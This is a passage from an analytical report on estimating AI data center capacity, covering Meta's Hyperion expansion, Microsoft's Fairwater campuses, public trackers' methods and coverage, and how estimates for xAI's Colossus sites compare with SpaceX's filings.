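Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* describes a much larger project, with Meta expanding the campus to nearly 10 million square feet and 5 GW of IT capacity. Axios' *Meta confirms expansion of $50B data center* (2026) dates Meta's confirmation to July 13.

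Most of the difference comes from a second data center. Burgess (2026), another consultant who testified for the critics, explains that Entergy's newer application covers "Project Evest", next to the first site. Its customer is Evest LLC, while the first data center belongs to Laidley LLC, and Meta owns both companies. A researcher who searched the case files only for "Hyperion" or "Laidley" could miss the expansion. The two applications together cover ten gas plants:

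| Gas plants | Capacity (MW) | Planned start | Data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin Farms 1 and 2 | 1,508 | December 2028 | First |
| Waterford | 754 | December 2029 | First |
| Richland 1 and 2 | 1,508 | March 2030 | Evest |
| Richland 3 and 4 | 1,508 | October 2030 | Evest |
| Pointe Coupee 1 and 2 | 1,508 | December 2030 | Evest |
| Pointe Coupee 3 | 754 | June 2031 | Evest |
| **Total** | **7,540** | | |

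The 5 GW could cover both data centers or only Evest. T&D World's *Entergy boosts four-year capex plan by $14B on back of Meta deal* says the deal is for another data center and that the plan could grow to 5 GW. If that means Evest alone, Meta would have about 7 GW in all.

The state's wording and the floor area both fit a total of 5 GW for the whole campus better than 7 GW. The original plan had a little over 4 million square feet, so 2,064 MW comes to roughly 500 watts per square foot. Spreading 5 GW over nearly 10 million square feet gives almost the same density, while 7 GW would require about 700 watts per square foot. If the whole campus has 5 GW, Evest accounts for about 2.9 GW.

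The power plants' capacity also fits this reading. At a peak PUE of 1.2, 5 GW of IT power requires a supply of 6 GW, which would leave a fifth of the ten plants' capacity for breakdowns and other customers. For 7 GW of IT power, Meta would need about 8.5 GW, more than all ten plants could produce. This is weaker evidence than the floor area, because the first three plants also fall short of the load they serve.

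The same confusion between plants and demand explains why two published comparisons with New Orleans differ. Axios writes that the data center could use around six times the city's peak demand of about 1,200 MW. The sixfold figure comes from the capacity of the ten plants. *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents* (2026), from the energy research institute IEEFA, gives a multiple of about four, or 4.8 GW, which is closer to what Meta plans to use.

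Epoch AI's 2,064 MW is therefore a forecast for the first data center at the end of 2029, while the state's planned 5 GW covers both data centers, so adding the two figures would count the first one twice. Burgess gives September 2031 as the date when Evest would reach its full contracted demand.

The plan could still change. *Two hearings stand between Meta and its power buildout* (Mckendry, 2026) reports that at the end of September, two hearings remained before Entergy could get all the approvals it wanted. Hawkins describes the seven new plants as still lacking approval in November. Burgess considers the overlapping construction dates a significant risk and recommends approving only the first two plants for now. If the commission agrees, most of Evest's power will probably arrive later than the table shows.

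Outsiders also can't check the demand that is supposed to justify the plants. Entergy relied on figures from Meta, which tried to block a subpoena for more detail. A commission judge upheld the subpoena in August, but Meta asked the full commission to review the decision. Arbaje (2026) explains in *As Entergy pushes to fast-track 10 new gas plants for Meta* that by October, critics were taking the dispute over Meta's undisclosed demand to court.

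The expansion was visible on the ground before it appeared in any of these filings. Goldman (2026), in *Meta's Hyperion AI data center will sprawl*, reported in February that Meta had bought roughly 1,400 acres beside its original 2,250. Goldman saw heavy equipment and utility markings on the land seven weeks before the date of Entergy's application. The parish assessor's records still listed the previous owner, and staff said new deeds can take time to appear. An image could have shown the machinery, but connecting it to Meta took interviews with people working around the site.

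### Fairwater Wisconsin: a redesign visible in the soil

Microsoft's campus in Mount Pleasant has one running building, with an estimated 369 MW of IT power. The building looked complete in a January 2026 image, but Epoch AI inferred from Microsoft's announcements that it wasn't yet fully operational. Epoch AI now counts all 369 MW from April 16, when Microsoft posted that Fairwater was becoming operational. Microsoft (2026) later said it brought equipment online and carried out startup work in April, and declared the building fully operational on June 23. Full capacity may therefore have come online up to ten weeks later than Epoch AI's timeline shows.

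The images were more useful for following Microsoft's plans. They showed that construction of the second phase had paused in January 2025 and that a third building had been started by that September. In May 2026, Epoch AI saw that workers had regraded the land to the northwest into a shape that fitted nine buildings instead of the original design. Someone extrapolating from the September image would probably have expected more buildings like the first.

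Regrading is good evidence of a new layout but weak evidence of power capacity. Epoch AI projects 2,263 MW of IT power for all eleven buildings. The first two account for 737 MW, which leaves an average of about 170 MW for each of the other nine, less than half of Building 1's 369 MW. Assuming that all eleven matched Building 1 would have given a total of more than 4 GW.

The projected computing capacity is even less certain, because it depends on chips that Microsoft has not yet installed. Epoch AI expects IT power to grow sixfold and computing capacity tenfold, which assumes that the nine later buildings will get about twice as much computing from each megawatt as the first two.

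Epoch AI expects the second building to open in February 2027, based partly on the gap between land clearing for the two buildings and partly on a March 2025 statement that the project was on track. Microsoft's June 2026 announcement instead gives 2028 for the second facility and says workers were still installing foundations and erecting steel, although Epoch AI had described the main shell as almost complete in May. Perhaps Microsoft's "second facility" includes more than Epoch AI's Building 2, in which case part of it could open earlier. Still, 2028 seems the better estimate because Microsoft's date is newer and the company controls the schedule.

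The May 2028 date for the other nine buildings also looks optimistic. To meet it, all nine would have to be running two years after the regrading, but Building 1 took 33 months from land clearing.

Epoch AI's third piece of evidence for the second building is a figure from the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in much of the central United States. MISO was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load in Mount Pleasant in 2026. At a peak PUE of 1.2, the one running building needs about 443 MW, or 30% of that, and two buildings would need only 884 MW. Epoch AI acknowledges that MISO's figure doesn't fully match its own estimates.

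MISO's number most likely reflects an earlier or faster plan. It would have been enough for three buildings like the first, with some margin, so it may date from the design that Microsoft replaced. It is good evidence that Microsoft wanted a very large connection, but weak evidence of when the second building will open.

### Fairwater Atlanta: the same design with a landlord

The other Fairwater campus is in Fayetteville, near Atlanta. QTS, a data center developer, built it and leases it to Microsoft. Epoch AI estimates that the campus has 636 MW of IT power, about 70% more than the Wisconsin campus, which Microsoft announced as its flagship.

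The first two buildings were running by October 2025, with 321 MW. Epoch AI thought Building 1 looked ready sooner, but counted the two together because the Fairwater design pairs them. By February 2026, Building 4 had its roof and apparently all its mechanical equipment, though there was still a lot of construction around it. In mid-May, some equipment was still sitting around the perimeter, which Epoch AI took as a sign of commissioning. It dates the start of Buildings 3 and 4 to June 14, bringing the total to 636 MW.

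Each Atlanta building has about 160 MW, so two of them are comparable to what Epoch AI counts as one building in Wisconsin. The nine planned Wisconsin buildings, at 170 MW each, are closer in capacity to a single Atlanta building. Building counts are therefore a poor way to compare the two campuses, even though the company and design family are the same.

| | Wisconsin | Atlanta |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing began | July 2023 | April 2023 |
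| First building or pair running | April 2026 | October 2025 |
| Months from clearing to running | 33 | 30 |
| Running IT power (MW) | 369 | 636 |
| Running buildings | 1 | 4 |
| Computing (thousand H100e) | 446 | 769 |
| Projected IT power (MW) | 2,263 | 636 |

Both campuses have about 1,210 H100e per megawatt, mostly because Epoch AI assumes Nvidia's B200 at both, so the match is little evidence that they use the same chips. The evidence is better for Atlanta, where Microsoft has disclosed that it uses GB200 servers. Epoch AI lists OpenAI only as a likely user of each campus.

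### What the images could not supply

At three of the four campuses, buildings looked finished well before Epoch AI counted them as running. The Hyperion figure below assumes that its nine buildings will share the projected capacity equally:

| Campus and image date | IT power in buildings that looked finished (MW) | IT power counted as running (MW) | What the image could not supply |
|---|---|---|---|
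| Abilene, March 2026 | 412 | 206 | Oracle's figure for power in use |
| Hyperion, September 2026 | About 690 | 0 | Entergy's schedule for its gas plants |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, January 2026 | 369 | 0 | Microsoft's announcement of the start |

The delay behind these gaps was about two months in Abilene and about three in Wisconsin, but it could be more than two years at Hyperion. A researcher looking only at the roofs could not tell a short delay from a long one.

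Images tracked the final stages of construction in Atlanta reasonably well, but they could not show that QTS was building the campus for Microsoft, so a lease would have been more useful than a start date. They also cannot identify the tenant of two further buildings under construction, which is still unknown. If these buildings match the existing ones, they will add about 320 MW, increasing the campus's capacity by about half.

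## Public trackers and what share of AI computing they cover

Nobody has a complete list of the world's AI data centers. Owners don't have to enter their sites in any central register (Data Center Map, *About our Data*), so each tracker compiles a list by its own rules, and totals from two careful trackers can differ severalfold.

### The main databases

Epoch AI has published two databases, *GPU clusters* and the newer *AI Data Centers*. Its researchers compiled *GPU clusters* mostly from text. They searched the web for phrases such as "AI supercomputer", used the language model GPT-4o to extract names from the articles, and looked up each cluster of chips by hand. The list grew to more than 500 clusters, but Epoch AI now calls it deprecated and directs readers to *AI Data Centers*.

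Each entry in the newer database comes with its main sources and a spreadsheet of the calculations, according to Epoch AI's *Records*. An outsider who disagrees with an assumption can change it and see the effect on the estimate.

The commercial trackers cover far more sites, but the public can't check most of their work. SemiAnalysis follows more than 6,000 facilities and sells the results as an Excel workbook, updated quarterly. It advertises a split between training and inference for individual buildings. Some of that must come from modeling, because observers can rarely tell from a building which of the two it is for.

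According to its technical documentation, *Datacenters*, SynMax gets each site's capacity, owner and coordinates from IIR Energy, then adds construction dates from satellite images. SynMax is therefore a useful check on IIR's dates but not on its capacity figures. This probably explains why SynMax lists only 114 MW for Microsoft's Fairwater building in Wisconsin, even though it flew a drone over the building.

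Cleanview started with state air permits and then searched developers' websites, investor filings and local news. Its *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* says that one project in a permit could lead to another 20 on the developer's website, and that three people spent most of a summer on the first version of the tracker. Cleanview now lists 4,649 data centers on 1,567 US campuses.

Two other firms write mainly for the energy industry and investors. Sightline Climate (2026) tracks large announced projects and published its first Data Center Outlook in February 2026. BloombergNEF, Bloomberg's energy research arm, publishes forecasts and counts data center construction in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026).

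Data Center Map is a general directory that has run since 2007. Operators add their own listings to attract customers, so it is more useful for finding colocation space to rent than for finding AI campuses that their operators keep secret. Only 5,010 of its 13,525 listings include a power figure.

| Database | What it lists | Main evidence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, AI Data Centers | 99 mostly large AI sites | Images, permits, company statements | Free to reuse with credit |
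| Epoch AI, GPU Clusters | 500+ chip clusters, now deprecated | News, papers, existing lists | Free, with Chinese entries anonymized |
| SemiAnalysis | 6,000+ facilities worldwide | Property records, permits, images | Sold to cloud companies, suppliers and investors |
| SynMax | Data centers worldwide | IIR's records, satellite dates | Clients only |
| Cleanview | 4,649 US data centers | Permits, filings, news, images | Subscription, with a free project explorer |
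| Sightline Climate | 777 sites over 50 MW | Announcements and project milestones | Sold to energy companies and investors |
| BloombergNEF | 831 sites under construction | Reported construction starts | Free summaries, full reports for clients |
| Data Center Map | 13,525 listings of all kinds | Operators' entries, other databases | Free map, with paid premium listings |

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government lab, also compiles a list, the Open Source Data Center Atlas, from permits and news. The Federation of American Scientists mentions the atlas but cautions that such lists vary in completeness and accuracy. The academic inventory by Xie and colleagues, discussed above, isn't limited to AI sites.

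### How inclusion rules shape the totals

The biggest differences come from how far along a project must be before it counts. Arnold found 23.1 GW of IT capacity under construction worldwide at the end of September 2025. Five months later, Sightline Climate counted about 5 GW, but it included only projects over 50 MW that companies had announced since 2024 and planned to open in 2026. Arnold's total has no limits on size or opening date, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

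Totals based on announcements are much larger. Sightline's 777 sites add up to 190 GW. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) reports that the announced US pipeline grew by 101 GW in about seven months. That increase is more than six times the capacity Arnold found under construction in the country. Epoch AI leaves out planned sites until construction has started, so its total is closer to what exists.

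Data Center Map even lists plots with no known construction plans, which it calls "land banked." When Pew Research Center mapped American data centers, it combined these plots with planned sites and sites under construction. That is reasonable for showing where growth might happen, but some of the combined sites may never become data centers.

Minimum sizes range even more widely:

- Data Center Map accepts a site with 10 cabinets, or about 0.1 MW with ordinary racks.
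- The GPU Clusters database required 1,000 H100e for systems after 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*. That is about 1.2 MW of IT power if the chips are H100s.
- Sightline starts at 50 MW.
- The Uptime Institute starts at 100 MW. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals above that size in six months.

A 50 MW minimum would probably remove most of the projects outside the Americas from Arnold's count, in which sites average 55 MW in the Americas but only 11 MW elsewhere. Epoch AI has no fixed minimum and accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States to make its coverage more balanced, so its number of entries per country is a poor measure of each country's share.

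IT power and facility power can be confused even within one download. Epoch AI's main table lists IT power as "Current power (MW)", while its table of timelines lists facility power as "Power (MW)".

Totals also depend on what counts as AI. In April 2026 Epoch AI cut its projection for Meta's Prometheus from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e after an industry expert explained that six buildings, five ordinary data centers and one tent, were not for AI (Epoch AI, *Changelog*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that the grid supplied 64.4 GW to US data centers by the end of 2025, including ordinary cloud sites and crypto mines. That figure leaves out electricity that sites generate themselves, so subtracting Epoch AI's total from it wouldn't give the non-AI total.

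### How Epoch AI estimates its coverage

Epoch AI compares the sites it has mapped with its separate estimate of chip sales:

coverage = H100e at mapped sites / H100e of all AI chips sold

When the database opened in November 2025, it had 13 very large US sites with about 2.5 million H100 equivalents (H100e). That was about 17% of the roughly 15 million H100e that companies had bought by then, though Epoch AI gave the share as roughly 15%. The older list of more than 500 clusters had covered a similar share in March 2025, an estimated 10 to 20%.

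Coverage reached 44% with 86 sites in September 2026 and 46% on December 3, with 99 sites in the latest count. The 13 additional sites raised the share by only two percentage points, partly because total AI computing keeps growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the computing power of all chips ever sold grew at the same rate, it would rise by about a fifth between the two dates, and Epoch AI would have to map a fifth more computing just to keep its share constant.

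A rough calculation shows how much work the rise from 15% took. The five largest sites have about 1,100 H100e per megawatt. If that held for all 15.7 GW in the database, the mapped sites would have:

15,700 × 1,100 ≈ 17 million H100e

That is about seven times the computing capacity of the original 13 sites. Dividing it by 0.46 gives a world total of about 37 million H100e, close to what 15 million would reach after growing 2.5 times in a year. The mapped figure is probably a little high, since smaller and older sites tend to have less efficient chips.

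The 90% interval for the current estimate is 30% to 79%. With 17 million H100e mapped, that would imply a world total between 22 million and 57 million. Errors in the power estimates for individual sites can't explain such a wide range. Epoch AI thinks a single IT power estimate has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If those errors were independent, the total for 99 sites would be uncertain by less than 10%.

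The interval must therefore come mostly from errors that affect many sites at once, or from uncertainty in the sales total. One likely source is the assumed chip type, since a wrong guess about which chips Google bought could affect the estimate for every Google site.

Chip sales are also uncertain. The sales figures come from financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Some chips also sit in warehouses or unfinished buildings for a time. At the current growth rate, the latest quarter accounts for about a fifth of all the computing ever sold. If the sales total included that quarter but none of its chips were running yet, the true coverage would be 58% instead of 46%.

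Epoch AI appears to have mapped about half of the world's AI computing, though the share could be as low as a third. The rest is probably spread over many smaller or less visible sites.

SynMax reports a much higher coverage figure in *You Asked for Our Recipe. Here It Is*, where it says it monitors more than 90% of US projects. That is presumably a share of the projects in IIR's database, whereas Epoch AI's denominator includes chips at sites that no one has found, so the two percentages aren't comparable.

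### Which data center is the largest?

At the start of 2026, SemiAnalysis ranked Google's clusters around Omaha, Nebraska, and Columbus, Ohio, as the largest and second-largest AI sites, and Amazon's New Carlisle campus as the fourth. Epoch AI, by contrast, listed New Carlisle as the first site to reach a gigawatt. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) attributes the disagreement to different methods.

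SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI differ mainly in what they count as one site. SemiAnalysis combines campuses if fast network links let a company train a model across them. Its Omaha cluster includes Council Bluffs, across the Missouri River in Iowa. Epoch AI normally combines only buildings less than about 10 km apart, and lists Google Omaha and Google Council Bluffs (East) separately.

SemiAnalysis also includes ordinary cloud computing in its clusters. It estimated that the Columbus sites had more than a gigawatt in total, but only about 500 MW for AI. The article describes Epoch AI's gigawatt milestone as IT power, although the original forecast was for facility power. At a peak PUE of 1.2, New Carlisle would reach a gigawatt of facility power with only 833 MW of IT power.

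Cleanview's figures differ from Epoch AI's for another reason. The third column below converts Epoch AI's estimates to facility power, using its default ratios:

| Site | Epoch AI, IT power (MW) | Converted to facility power (MW) | Cleanview (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,154 | 1,200 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 1,244 | 2,202 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,744 | 2,844 |

The conversion removes nearly all of the difference at Abilene, where Epoch AI thinks all eight buildings are running. It leaves gaps of about a gigawatt each at New Carlisle and Colossus 2. Cleanview's figure for New Carlisle probably includes unfinished buildings, since Epoch AI expects another 14 halls there by March 2028. The gap at Colossus 2 may have the same cause, but that is less clear.

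Rankings can also change within weeks. In its latest update, Epoch AI moved Colossus 2 ahead of New Carlisle, but a summary of its work still lists New Carlisle as the largest known AI data center, with about 700,000 H100e.

### Before quoting a figure

Databases differ in what each row represents, so adding up rows can count the same capacity more than once. Cleanview uses one row per building or phase. According to Scollard's *Data center dataset schema and definitions*, each data center row in Wood Mackenzie's dataset is an announcement of new construction or an expansion, so a site that expands can appear more than once. SynMax adds new rows when it updates a unit, and its sample data has nine rows for three 36 MW Google units in Clarksville, Tennessee. Adding up the capacity column would give 324 MW, but the units total 108 MW. Another SynMax sample record places a data center named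 after King of Prussia, Pennsylvania, in Illinois, although its coordinates are in Pennsylvania.

A tracker's count can rise because it finds existing data centers as well as because new ones are built. Construction Dive (2026) used Cleanview's data to report that planned US projects rose by 203% between March and August 2026 and operating ones by 124%. Most of the increase in operating sites must have come from Cleanview finding data centers that already existed, because builders can't have more than doubled the number of working data centers in five months. By S&P Global's figures, the grid power supplied to US data centers rose by only 25% in all of 2025.

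Trackers also define project status differently. Cleanview's "Canceled" label includes postponed projects, so counting those rows would overstate how many projects developers had abandoned. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world’s data centers may be delayed* reports that Sightline, which counts cancellations separately, had found only nine cancellations.

Agreement between trackers may not be independent confirmation. Computecompute.org links data centers to the government approvals behind them, but Ungovr's *Data Center Data Sources* lists Epoch AI's databases as its baseline for location, operator and capacity. If computecompute.org and Epoch AI give the same megawatts for a data center, both figures may come from the same estimate. It is better to follow the links to the original permit, filing or company statement, and quote that with its date.

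## How capacity estimates compare with later disclosures

Trackers publish hundreds of capacity estimates, but owners have disclosed few figures precise enough to test them. Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases and described its cooling model's estimates as "near-perfect". In other cases it had only a reference value, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips, and the model's estimates were 77% to 118% of that value. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

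For an estimate of 100 MW, this means the true value should be between 71 and 140 MW four times out of five. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about half the estimates will be within a factor of 1.2 of the true value, and fewer than one in 100 will be off by more than a factor of two. Product specifications alone would give a much wider range, a factor of two either way.

The bell curve probably understates the chance of large errors, because the worst ones, like the fourfold overestimate at Fairwater, come from misidentifying equipment rather than measuring it slightly wrong.

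### Weaknesses of the test

Epoch AI reports its model's errors on the same reference data it used to tune the model. According to a footnote, the largest error was higher before this tuning, which also drew on theoretical considerations. The range of 77% to 118% therefore partly reflects how well the model fits data it was tuned on. A stronger test would be to freeze the model, publish estimates for new sites, and compare them with the figures the owners later disclose.

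The two near-perfect results are also somewhat closer than expected. If "near-perfect" means within 5%, a model with the spread of errors described above would achieve that twice in a row only about 2% of the time. The real odds are better, because cooling capacity can be estimated without allowing for other heat, which makes it easier to estimate than IT power. But tuning or luck probably helped. Epoch AI's published example of a close match is Google Omaha, where, as discussed earlier, it is unclear whether the figures cover one building or two.

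Many of the reference values are also estimates. For example, IT power calculated from a chip count depends on Epoch AI's multiplier of 1.14 for switches and other IT equipment. If the right multiplier at some site were 1.25, the reference value would be 9% too low, and a correct estimate from the cooling model would look 10% too high. Epoch AI reasonably trusts the chip-based method more than the cooling model, but agreement between the two doesn't prove that either is correct.

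The test also covers only sites where the cooling model applies and the owner has provided a figure to compare with the estimate. This excludes Amazon's standard buildings and sites with secretive owners. The error figures could be about right for large, well-documented American campuses but too low for other sites.

### Colossus 2 before the share filing

Colossus 2, xAI's second data center in Memphis, provides the best later check, because two groups published estimates before the company released detailed figures.

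*xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reports 119 air-cooled chillers at the site on August 22, 2025. It estimates their cooling capacity at roughly 200 MW, or about 1.7 MW per chiller, enough for around 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers in an image from September 8 and also estimated 200 MW.

On January 17, 2026, Elon Musk posted that Colossus 2 was operational, was the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world", and would reach 1.5 GW in April. Two days later, Epoch AI replied that the site didn't have enough cooling to run 550,000 Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter. According to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the site had 350 MW of cooling and expected it to reach 1 GW by May.

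With the cooling overhead of 1.08 to 1.16 calculated earlier, 350 MW of cooling supports about 300 to 325 MW of IT power. Running 550,000 Blackwell chips would take about 1,200 MW. Epoch AI could reject the claim without a very accurate model, because even twice its estimate of cooling capacity would be only 700 MW.

### The figures in SpaceX's filing

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and then prepared to sell shares to the public, which meant filing a prospectus, known as an S-1. Epoch AI quotes its figures for each group of chips at Colossus 2. The filing calls these figures "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean the power of the servers without network switches and other IT equipment. It therefore multiplies them by 1.14:

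| Group of chips | Chips | Server power (MW) | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cluster | 110,000 GB200 | 210 | 239 |
| Second cluster | 110,000 GB300 | 220 | 251 |
| Next expansion | At least 220,000 GB300 | Over 400 | Over 456 |
| **Total** | **At least 440,000** | **Over 830** | **Over 946** |

Epoch AI's interpretation of "compute power" as server power alone is plausible. The filing's figure for the first cluster works out to 1,909 watts per chip. That is closer to the 1,836 watts that Epoch AI's multipliers give for a B200 chip with its share of the server than to the 2,093 watts they give once switches and other IT equipment are included. But if SpaceX's figure already included that equipment, all of the IT power figures in the table would be 14% too high.

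The 946 MW total could also be too low, because the filing gives only minimums for the expansion. If the expansion's chips use as much power as those in the second cluster, 220,000 of them would need 440 MW, and the site's total IT power would be about 990 MW.

The 2025 chiller count gave an estimate that was too low by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4. It found 200 MW of cooling capacity, which supports 172 to 185 MW of IT power after allowing for other heat. That is 72 to 77% of the 239 MW implied by the filing. The filing's 210 MW figure is for server power, so it isn't directly comparable with the 200 MW of cooling, even though both sources give the same number of chips. The estimate is still a good result for a count made from above, especially since workers may have added chillers before the cluster started in October.

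The filing also supports Epoch AI in the dispute over whether Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), an amended version of the prospectus, says that Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together provided about 1.0 GW of compute power on March 31, ten weeks after Musk's post. Colossus 1 accounts for more than 300 MW of that, so Colossus 2 had at most about 700 MW even then. Musk may have been counting both sites, or chips that had yet to arrive, but his post named only Colossus 2 and described it as operational.

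The January estimate of 350 MW is consistent with the filing, but the filing allows only a rough check. Epoch AI counts the first cluster as running from October 2025 and the second by April 6, 2026, so the site's IT power in January could have been anywhere from 239 to 490 MW.

Later agreement between Epoch AI and the filing is weaker evidence, because Epoch AI used the filing to revise its entry and its researchers knew what figure to expect. For June 2026, Epoch AI lists 946 MW of IT power, taken from the filing. It estimates that the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW and the power supply about 900 MW, which are 90% and 95% of the filing's figure. These estimates still help confirm that SpaceX had built the expansion by then, which a filing about planned chips could not.

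### SpaceX's totals and Colossus 1

SpaceX also reports a total for all its data centers, which gives a rough check on Epoch AI's entries. The company calls it "Nameplate Compute Draw" and calculates it by multiplying the number of installed chips by their "all-in" power draw. It excludes cooling and other facility overhead but includes chips that aren't running. Fortune (2026) reports that the total reached 1.4 GW by the end of June 2026, up from 400 MW a year earlier.

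Epoch AI estimates 340 MW for Colossus 1. Adding Colossus 2 gives the comparison below. It isn't clear whether SpaceX's "all-in" figure includes switches, so the last two columns show both possibilities.

| Date | Epoch AI, both sites (MW of IT power) | SpaceX total (MW) | Ratio if SpaceX includes switches | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around April 1, 2026 | 830 | 1,000 | 83% | 73% |
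| End of June 2026 | 1,286 | 1,400 | 92% | 81% |

All four ratios are within a factor of 1.4, though the lowest is close to that limit. Epoch AI's figures are below SpaceX's in every case. One likely reason is that SpaceX counts chips once they are installed, while Epoch AI tries to count only those in use. Part of the expansion may have been installed but not yet in use at the end of March.

SpaceX's measure may also be too high. In mid-2025, before Colossus 2 was operating, it was 400 MW. But when Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of Colossus 1, the companies described the site as having more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips, according to Quartz (2026). Both figures could be correct if "more than 300" means nearly 400, or if SpaceX had chips elsewhere. The reference value is therefore uncertain by perhaps a quarter, which is too much to confirm that an estimate is accurate to within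 10%.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimated in September 2025, eight months before that announcement, that Colossus 1 had about 300 MW of capacity and 230,000 chips. Their estimate is a better test than a revised entry, although xAI had already disclosed much about the site.

Chip counts taken from filings can be wrong too. The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* adds up the current and planned chips in SpaceX's filings and gets about 540,000, including roughly 100,000 H100s. Colossus 1 alone has more than 220,000 chips, so the list must leave out over half of that site. Cleanview's mid-year count for Colossus 2 was too high. It listed roughly 550,000 chips, the figure circulating in January, while the filing accounts for at least 440,000, including the expansion.

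People can also mistake power supply for IT power. Cleanview estimates that Colossus 1 has about 500 MW of supply, with 300 MW from the grid and 198 MW from turbines. Epoch AI estimates 340 MW of IT power, which would need 476 MW of supply at a peak PUE of 1.4. The two estimates therefore agree well, even though the supply figure is almost 50% higher than the IT figure.

### Errors in what is running now

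At Abilene, Epoch AI estimated the size of buildings much more accurately than the number in use. Its database change log, *AI data centers updates*, shows that it raised its estimate of the campus's running capacity from 421 to 618 MW on October 28, 2026, seven weeks after Oracle disclosed the higher figure.

The same revision reduced the projected total for all eight buildings from 843 to 824 MW, or about 2%, so the estimate per building had been almost exactly right. But Epoch AI already had power and chip figures from the campus's builder, Crusoe, so this isn't independent evidence that the cooling model works. The twofold error of April 2026, described earlier, was also about which buildings were running.

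Epoch AI misjudged what five buildings at Meta's Prometheus campus were for. It had assumed that they held 129,000 H100 chips, but an industry expert said the chips were somewhere else. A better cooling model would not have prevented this error, because the buildings and their cooling equipment were real.

SpaceX's plans could make cooling equipment a less reliable guide to installed chip capacity. New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure* reports that the company intends to build more power and cooling than it initially has chips to fill. Musk explained that chips cost far more than the equipment around them, so it makes sense to have space ready when they arrive. SpaceX is targeting 20 GW of infrastructure by the end of 2027, but Musk expects installed chips to be closer to 10 GW than 5 GW. Even a perfect count of the coolers could then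 overstate chip capacity by a factor of two or more.

### Errors in chip type

On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the computing capacity of Huawei's data center in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100 equivalents. Its power estimate hardly changed, from 199 to 197 MW. Epoch AI had assumed the site held about 101,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. It now lists about 173,000 chips of four types, including 84,000 of Nvidia's H20, which has much less computing power than the H100.

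Forecasts can have the same problem. In October, Epoch AI lowered its projection for QTS Cedar Rapids, a campus in Iowa, from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e. It had expected the site to hold only Nvidia's new Rubin chips, but now expects about half the chips to be older B300s.

Plans for total power change as well. On November 6, Epoch AI projected 1,632 MW of IT power for Meta's Hyperion, and by the end of the month it had raised its projection to 2,064 MW. A later disclosure may reflect a new plan, so a gap between a forecast and a final figure doesn't always mean that the forecaster misread the evidence.

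### Errors in owner and user

Nobody seems to have measured how often trackers name the wrong owner or user, but revisions show that these labels are among the least stable parts of an entry. In its October update, Epoch AI changed the chip owner at VNET Bayin Ulanqab, a Chinese site, from VNET to ByteDance, and named Meta as both owner and user at Cedar Rapids. It marked all these new labels as speculative.

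A data center's user can also change without any visible construction. xAI built Colossus 1 for its own models, and Anthropic took over all of its capacity in 2026. Epoch AI's table of the largest data centers lists Anthropic as the site's user in September 2024, about 20 months before the deal. The table apparently applies the current user to every earlier date, which doesn't affect the tracking of size but would mislead someone studying who had the most computing power in 2024.

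Large sites may have several users, and public records of them can be incomplete. Bavto (2026) reports that Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for access to about 110,000 chips from October 2026. Epoch AI's August entry for Colossus 2 lists Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI as users, but not Google. If Google's chips are at Colossus 2, they could be as much as a quarter of the 440,000 in the filing.

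### How much confidence to give each kind of claim

An estimate of computing capacity combines the error in power with the error in chip type. Suppose that 80% of power estimates are within a factor of 1.4, and that 80% of guesses about the chips are within a factor of 1.5 in computing per megawatt. If the two errors are independent, the combined range is:

√((ln 1.4)² + (ln 1.5)²) ≈ 0.53

e^0.53 ≈ 1.7

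So about 80% of such estimates would be within a factor of 1.7. The 1.5 is a guess, chosen because the chip revisions at Wuhu and Cedar Rapids were a little larger than that and most entries have needed no such correction. Apart from Epoch AI's factor of 1.4, the margins below are also rough judgments based on these cases:

| Claim | Reasonable confidence |
|---|---|
| IT power of a finished building, backed by a company's power or chip figure | Usually within 10 to 15% |
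| IT power from cooling equipment alone | About 80% within a factor of 1.4, with occasional much larger errors |
| Power in use at a campus still under construction | Could be off by a factor of two until the owner gives a figure |
| Computing capacity when the chips are known | About as reliable as the power estimate |
| Computing capacity when the chips are assumed | About 80% within a factor of 1.7 |
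| Final capacity of a planned campus | Changes of a quarter or more are common |
| Chip owner | High if a filing or contract names the company, low if marked speculative |
| User | High only if the company has named the site, and only for that date |

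## Sites the methods miss: shared buildings, conversions and scattered capacity

Much of the AI computing that trackers haven't mapped is probably in buildings that are easy to see from above. But images may not show who occupies a building, whether its servers are used for AI, or whether it is working with another site hundreds of kilometers away.

### Colocation

In a colocation building, several companies may share the same cooling units, generators and substation. Counting the equipment gives an estimate for the building but not for each tenant, and a tenant can install AI chips without changing anything outside.

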